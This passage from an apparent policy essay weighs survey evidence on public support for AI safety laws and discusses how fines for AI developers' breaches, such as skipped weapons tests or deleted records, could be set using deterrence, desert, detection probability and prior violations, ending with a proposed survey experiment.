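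Most of this research involved personal injuries or ordinary crimes, in which participants could easily picture the victim. People may be less sure what penalty a company deserves for skipping a test on a model that turns out to be harmless.

### What AI surveys have asked about penalties

For its *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026), which Anthropic sponsored, the MassINC Polling Group interviewed 1,264 registered voters in Massachusetts between 23 June and 1 July. One question was whether big AI companies should have to "pay up to $1 million for each violation" of the state's AI safety laws. Fifty-six percent strongly supported this and 21% somewhat supported it, while 11% were opposed and 12% didn't know or wouldn't answer.

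The fine was the least popular of the nine rules in the survey, with 77% support. Support for the other eight ranged from 85% to 91%, and was highest for a duty to report urgent safety problems within 24 hours. Koczela (2026) reports in *How Massachusetts Sees AI* that, on average, 56% of Republicans strongly supported each rule, compared with 68% of all voters.

It is hard to tell why opponents disliked the fine. Some may have thought $1 million was too harsh, and others that it was too little to matter. The pollsters tested only one amount, didn't mention how much these companies earn, and didn't distinguish a late report from a skipped weapons test. A million dollars sounds like a lot to most people, but it is very little for a frontier developer. The poll therefore shows that most voters in one state accept California's existing maximum fine, but not that they would reject a higher one.

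Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) reports that 59% of 2,000 adults thought people who suffer from "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" should be able to hold AI developers or the companies that deploy their systems liable, while 20% thought Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm. The Bullfinch Group conducted the poll online from 6 to 11 September 2025 for Demand Progress, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation.

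The wording probably contributed to that result, because the option to protect companies mentioned an AI service that helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon, which few people would want to excuse. An older poll, described in the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, found 73% in favor of liability and 11% against. Both polls concern payment for harm, so they provide little evidence of how people would view a fine for a broken promise that hurt nobody.

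The best-known surveys of 2025 and 2026 mostly asked about rules and oversight:

- The AI Policy Institute, a research group that conducts its own polls, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. As AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports, 78% preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation, which 8% chose.
- The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026 at its own expense. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported making developers publish their safety-test results, and 80% supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky system.
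- Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project on a national survey in 2025. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.
- Researchers at RAND surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found that 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable systems at 6 or more out of 10.

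None of these results concerns the size of a fine, prison for executives or higher penalties for repeat violations. Support for mandatory standards doesn't imply support for a $400 million fine, because a person can want a rule and expect companies to follow it without having thought about the penalty for breaking it.

Survey answers also depend on the alternatives offered. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems to no regulation, but only 21% chose the same ban over mandatory safeguards. Similarly, people might support a large fine if the only alternative is no penalty, but prefer a court-ordered test if the pollster offers that too.

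Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports support for a law that would be far more costly to AI companies than any fine, because it would make them transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Sixty-nine percent of respondents supported it, or 64% when the question named Senator Bernie Sanders as the law's author. That is fairly similar to the support for a $1 million fine in the Massachusetts poll, which is a reason to doubt that such percentages measure how much money people think is appropriate. The comparison is imperfect, since the stock transfer isn't a punishment and the two polls covered different populations.

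### Ranking breaches and setting amounts

Because people agree on rankings more than on amounts, a legislature could use public judgment to decide which breaches are worse and base the dollar amounts on something else. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade suggested a similar approach to punitive damages, in which jurors would rate how severely to punish a company and a judge or legislature would convert the rating into money.

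Suppose that people rate breaches by an AI developer, giving a late quarterly summary 1 out of 6, a skipped weapons test 4, and the knowing release of a model without its promised weapons filters 6. Legislators could turn these ratings into maximum fines of 0.01%, 1% and 3% of annual revenue, or $4 million, $400 million and $1.2 billion for the example developer. The ratings are invented, but a schedule like this would at least set different maximums for the late summary and the knowing release, which SB 53 does not.

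The percentages would have to come from the gain or from turnover, because the ratings don't contain them. Turnover has some support in the jury research, where Kahneman and his colleagues found that participants awarded more against larger companies. People seem to accept that a punishment has to be larger to affect a larger company. The gain is more important for deterrence and is also easy to explain to the public, since few people would think it fair for a developer to make $100 million from breaking a promise and keep $99 million of it.

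How people rank cases can also change depending on whether they see them separately or together. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2002), Sunstein, Kahneman, Schkade and Ritov asked people about a case of physical injury and a case of financial loss. Participants who saw only one case awarded more for the financial loss, but most of those who saw both wanted a larger award for the injury. People who judge a case alone compare it with other cases of the same kind, so a shocking financial fraud can seem worse than an ordinary injury.

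A legislature that considers one breach at a time could make the same mistake. A false safety report might look terrible compared with other false reports, while a missing filter might look like a technical lapse. Asking people about every breach in the schedule together would be better. Nobody seems to have tested whether the public ranks breaches of AI safety frameworks consistently, and some rankings may depend on knowing what a test or a filter does.

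### When detection is unlikely

Fines that deter can be very different from fines that people consider fair, mainly because of the detection multiplier, which raises a fine as the probability of sanction falls. If a developer saves $30 million by not keeping proper test records, and the state punishes only 5% of such breaches, the fine has to exceed $600 million to deter this. Another developer gains $20 million by releasing a model without its weapons filters. Outsiders notice quickly, so the probability of sanction is 80%, and a fine above $25 million is enough.

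On these figures, the penalty for poor record-keeping would be 24 times the penalty for endangering the public. Most people would probably call that absurd, and a judge might too. The developer with poor records could fairly complain that it was paying for 19 other companies that weren't caught.

For the missing filters, the deserved fine is higher than the one needed for deterrence, so the state can simply impose the higher fine. The main drawback of a higher fine is that it does more harm to an honest developer whom a court punishes by mistake, but such mistakes are less likely with a missing filter than with an ambiguous test result.

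The records breach is a harder problem, because deterring it requires a larger fine than people would think it deserves. The state could avoid most of this conflict by making the breach easier to detect. If developers had to deposit their test records with a regulator before each release, its staff could easily see if any were missing. With a 90% probability of sanction, a fine of about $33 million would be enough to deter the breach.

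The state could also punish concealment separately, as with a false report about a skipped test. If deleting the records raised the fine needed for deterrence from $400 million to $1 billion, the state could describe the extra $600 million as the penalty for deleting evidence. The developer would pay the same amount as under a detection multiplier, but the extra would be for something it did, and people generally think a cover-up makes a wrong worse.

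When a breach is hard to detect because the state has too few inspectors, many voters see a higher fine as making the developer pay for the government's failure. Legislators could still adopt the higher fine, and they might defend it by pointing to the profit that developers expect to make from breaches. But the objection is likely to return on appeal, when the company's lawyers argue that the fine is out of proportion to the breach.

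### Prior violations

Higher fines for repeat violations are more likely to satisfy both principles. They add deterrence in some circumstances, and they seem fair to many people because a company that has already paid a fine can't claim it didn't understand the rule.

Legal philosophers disagree about whether repeat offenders deserve heavier penalties. George Fletcher argued that an offender who has served his sentence has already been punished for the first offense, so a heavier sentence for the second punishes him again for the first. Andrew von Hirsch defended a limited increase. In his view, a first offender deserves some leniency because anyone can lapse once, but he loses that leniency gradually as he reoffends. After a few offenses he receives the full penalty, and further offenses don't increase it.

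The two views would produce different schedules. Under von Hirsch's approach, a developer might pay half the normal fine for its first late report and the full fine from the third one on. If the fine instead tripled with each late report, it would soon exceed the fine for failing to test a model for weapons risks. The principle of desert therefore seems to support raising fines for repeat breaches only up to a limit, which should depend on how serious the breach is.

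The public is less divided than philosophers about punishing repeat offenders more severely, at least when the offenders are individuals. In *Punishing Persistent Offenders* (2008), the criminologist Julian Roberts reviewed research on sentencing and found broad public support for the practice. It is unclear whether people feel the same about companies. Unlike a repeat burglar, a developer may have replaced its chief executive and most of its safety team since its first offence. People might excuse the new managers, or they might conclude that the whole company can't be trusted.

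None of the AI surveys described above asked how large an increase people would accept, so evidence on this is missing too. People might find New York's threefold increase too harsh for a second late filing and too mild for a second release without weapons filters.

### Should legislators follow public judgment?

Public support can make a penalty schedule easier to apply and harder to repeal. Sargent and colleagues argue that without public support, even well-designed oversight may run into political resistance, and they cite research linking trust in institutions to compliance with rules on new technology. Robinson and Darley argued more broadly in *The Utility of Desert* (1997) that people are more willing to obey the law when its punishments match their sense of justice.

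The second argument is weaker for AI developers than for the general public. A dozen companies with large legal departments probably won't decide whether to run a test based on whether the penalty schedule matches community values. But their employees might be more willing to report a breach if they expect the punishment to be fair. Judges may also be more willing to impose a fair punishment, since those in Baron and Ritov's study had much the same intuitions as everyone else.

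Public opinion could also protect a penalty schedule from lobbying. Legislators cut the maximum fines in California and New York by 90% before the laws took effect. Those cuts might have been harder to make if voters had known the amounts and strongly preferred the higher ones. In Massachusetts, however, 81% of voters in the MassINC poll had heard little or nothing about the state's efforts to regulate powerful AI systems, which means few of them would have noticed a similar change.

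The public's lack of knowledge is the best reason not to let it choose the penalty amounts. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. People who can't say whom to trust about a model's safety are unlikely to know what a month's lead over rivals is worth, which most executives at other companies couldn't estimate either.

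People can also punish the conduct that a safety law should encourage. *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (Viscusi, 2000) found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save, and that a company that placed a higher value on human life could face a larger award. An AI developer that writes down the risks of a release might look more callous after an accident than one that never examined them. If a penalty schedule reflected that reaction, developers would have a reason to keep fewer records.

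Anger after an incident may also shape the penalties people demand. In October, Sanders (2026) called on prosecutors to charge AI chief executives when their products break the law. *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them*, an opinion piece published in Common Dreams the month before, also argued for criminal liability. The demand has some basis, since personal liability can deter managers whom a company's fine would not affect. But a law written in the weeks after an attack might focus on the kind of harm that has just occurred and neglect breaches that haven't hurt anyone yet. The jury experiments point to the same risk, because awards rose with the harm to the victim.

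Public opinion about AI in general hasn't changed much in recent polls. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026 found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society. The figure was 36% in August, but a three-point difference could easily be chance. The University of Maryland found that 79% of Americans wanted AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024. Anger at a particular company may still rise much faster than general opinion shifts, and neither poll measured how severely people wanted to punish anyone.

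Legislators can reduce the influence of anger by setting the penalty schedule before the next accident. A public ranking of breaches, made while no developer is in the news, would be a better basis than a vote taken during a scandal. The state could then review the amounts every few years as revenues and gains change, but keep the ranking unless people's views have clearly shifted.

Low trust in institutions is another reason to write the schedule down. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier surveys, reports that majorities supported AI regulation but doubted that either companies or governments could carry it out well. When the RAND researchers asked whom people would trust to manage and operate advanced AI, the most common answer was "none of the above". If officials have wide discretion over fines,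 people who distrust them may suspect that a small fine is a favor or a large one is revenge. A published schedule would let outsiders check whether two developers had paid similar fines for similar breaches.

### A survey experiment

A survey experiment could test what people think of particular fines rather than of regulation in general. Every respondent would read about a company with annual revenue of $40 billion that promised to test its new model for biological-weapons risks. It skipped the test, released the model a month early and gained $100 million. Nobody was hurt. A court then fined the company. Respondents would say whether the fine was too low, about right or too high.

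The researchers would randomly vary three details, as the table shows.

| Detail | Versions | Answer based on deterrence | Answer based on desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the fine | $1 million, $100 million, $400 million or $1.2 billion | Too low if the company could still expect a profit | Too low if the fine doesn't match the seriousness of the breach |
| Probability of sanction | 50%; 10% because the state has few inspectors; 10% because the company deleted its records | The fine should be higher at 10%, whatever the reason | The fine should be higher only if the company deleted its records |
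| Prior violations | None, one or two similar violations | The fine should be higher if the record suggests a larger gain or if the company expects to face the rule again | The fine should probably be higher, up to a limit |

The $400 million fine is especially useful for testing whether people care about deterrence, because it is twice what deterrence requires at a 50% probability of sanction but less than half of what it requires at 10%. People who care about deterrence should be much more likely to call the fine too low at 10%. If respondents call it too low only when the company deleted its records, legislators would do better to punish concealment than to apply a general multiplier.

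Combining the versions gives 36 descriptions. With 3,600 respondents, 100 people would read each description and 1,200 would read each version of the detection details. The difference between two of those versions could then be measured to within about four percentage points, assuming a simple random sample with evenly divided answers. The survey would be less able to show whether a prior violation matters more when detection is unlikely, because the margin of error for that comparison would be about ten points. A survey the size of the AI Policy Institute's would have only 28 people reading each description.

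Respondents should first judge a single case, so that comparing cases doesn't reveal which details the researchers are studying. They could then compare two cases that differ only in the probability of sanction. Someone who ignores detection when judging a single case might agree that it matters when the comparison makes the difference obvious. If most people still reject a higher fine for the case less likely to be sanctioned, they object to the principle rather than having overlooked it.

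A separate group could name a fine in dollars instead of judging one. Only half of this group would learn the company's revenue and its gain from the breach. If that half gave much more consistent answers, this would support using gain or revenue to set fines. The researchers would have to check that people hadn't copied one of the numbers, perhaps by giving some of them a different but equally plausible gain.

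The description should not name a real developer, since respondents' opinions of OpenAI or Anthropic could affect their answers. A sponsor with no stake in the fines would make the results easier to trust. The researchers should also publish their questions and planned comparisons in advance, partly because Dreksler and colleagues found that inconsistent wording makes AI surveys hard to compare. After the next major incident, the researchers could put the same questions to new respondents and measure how much anger changes the fines people want.
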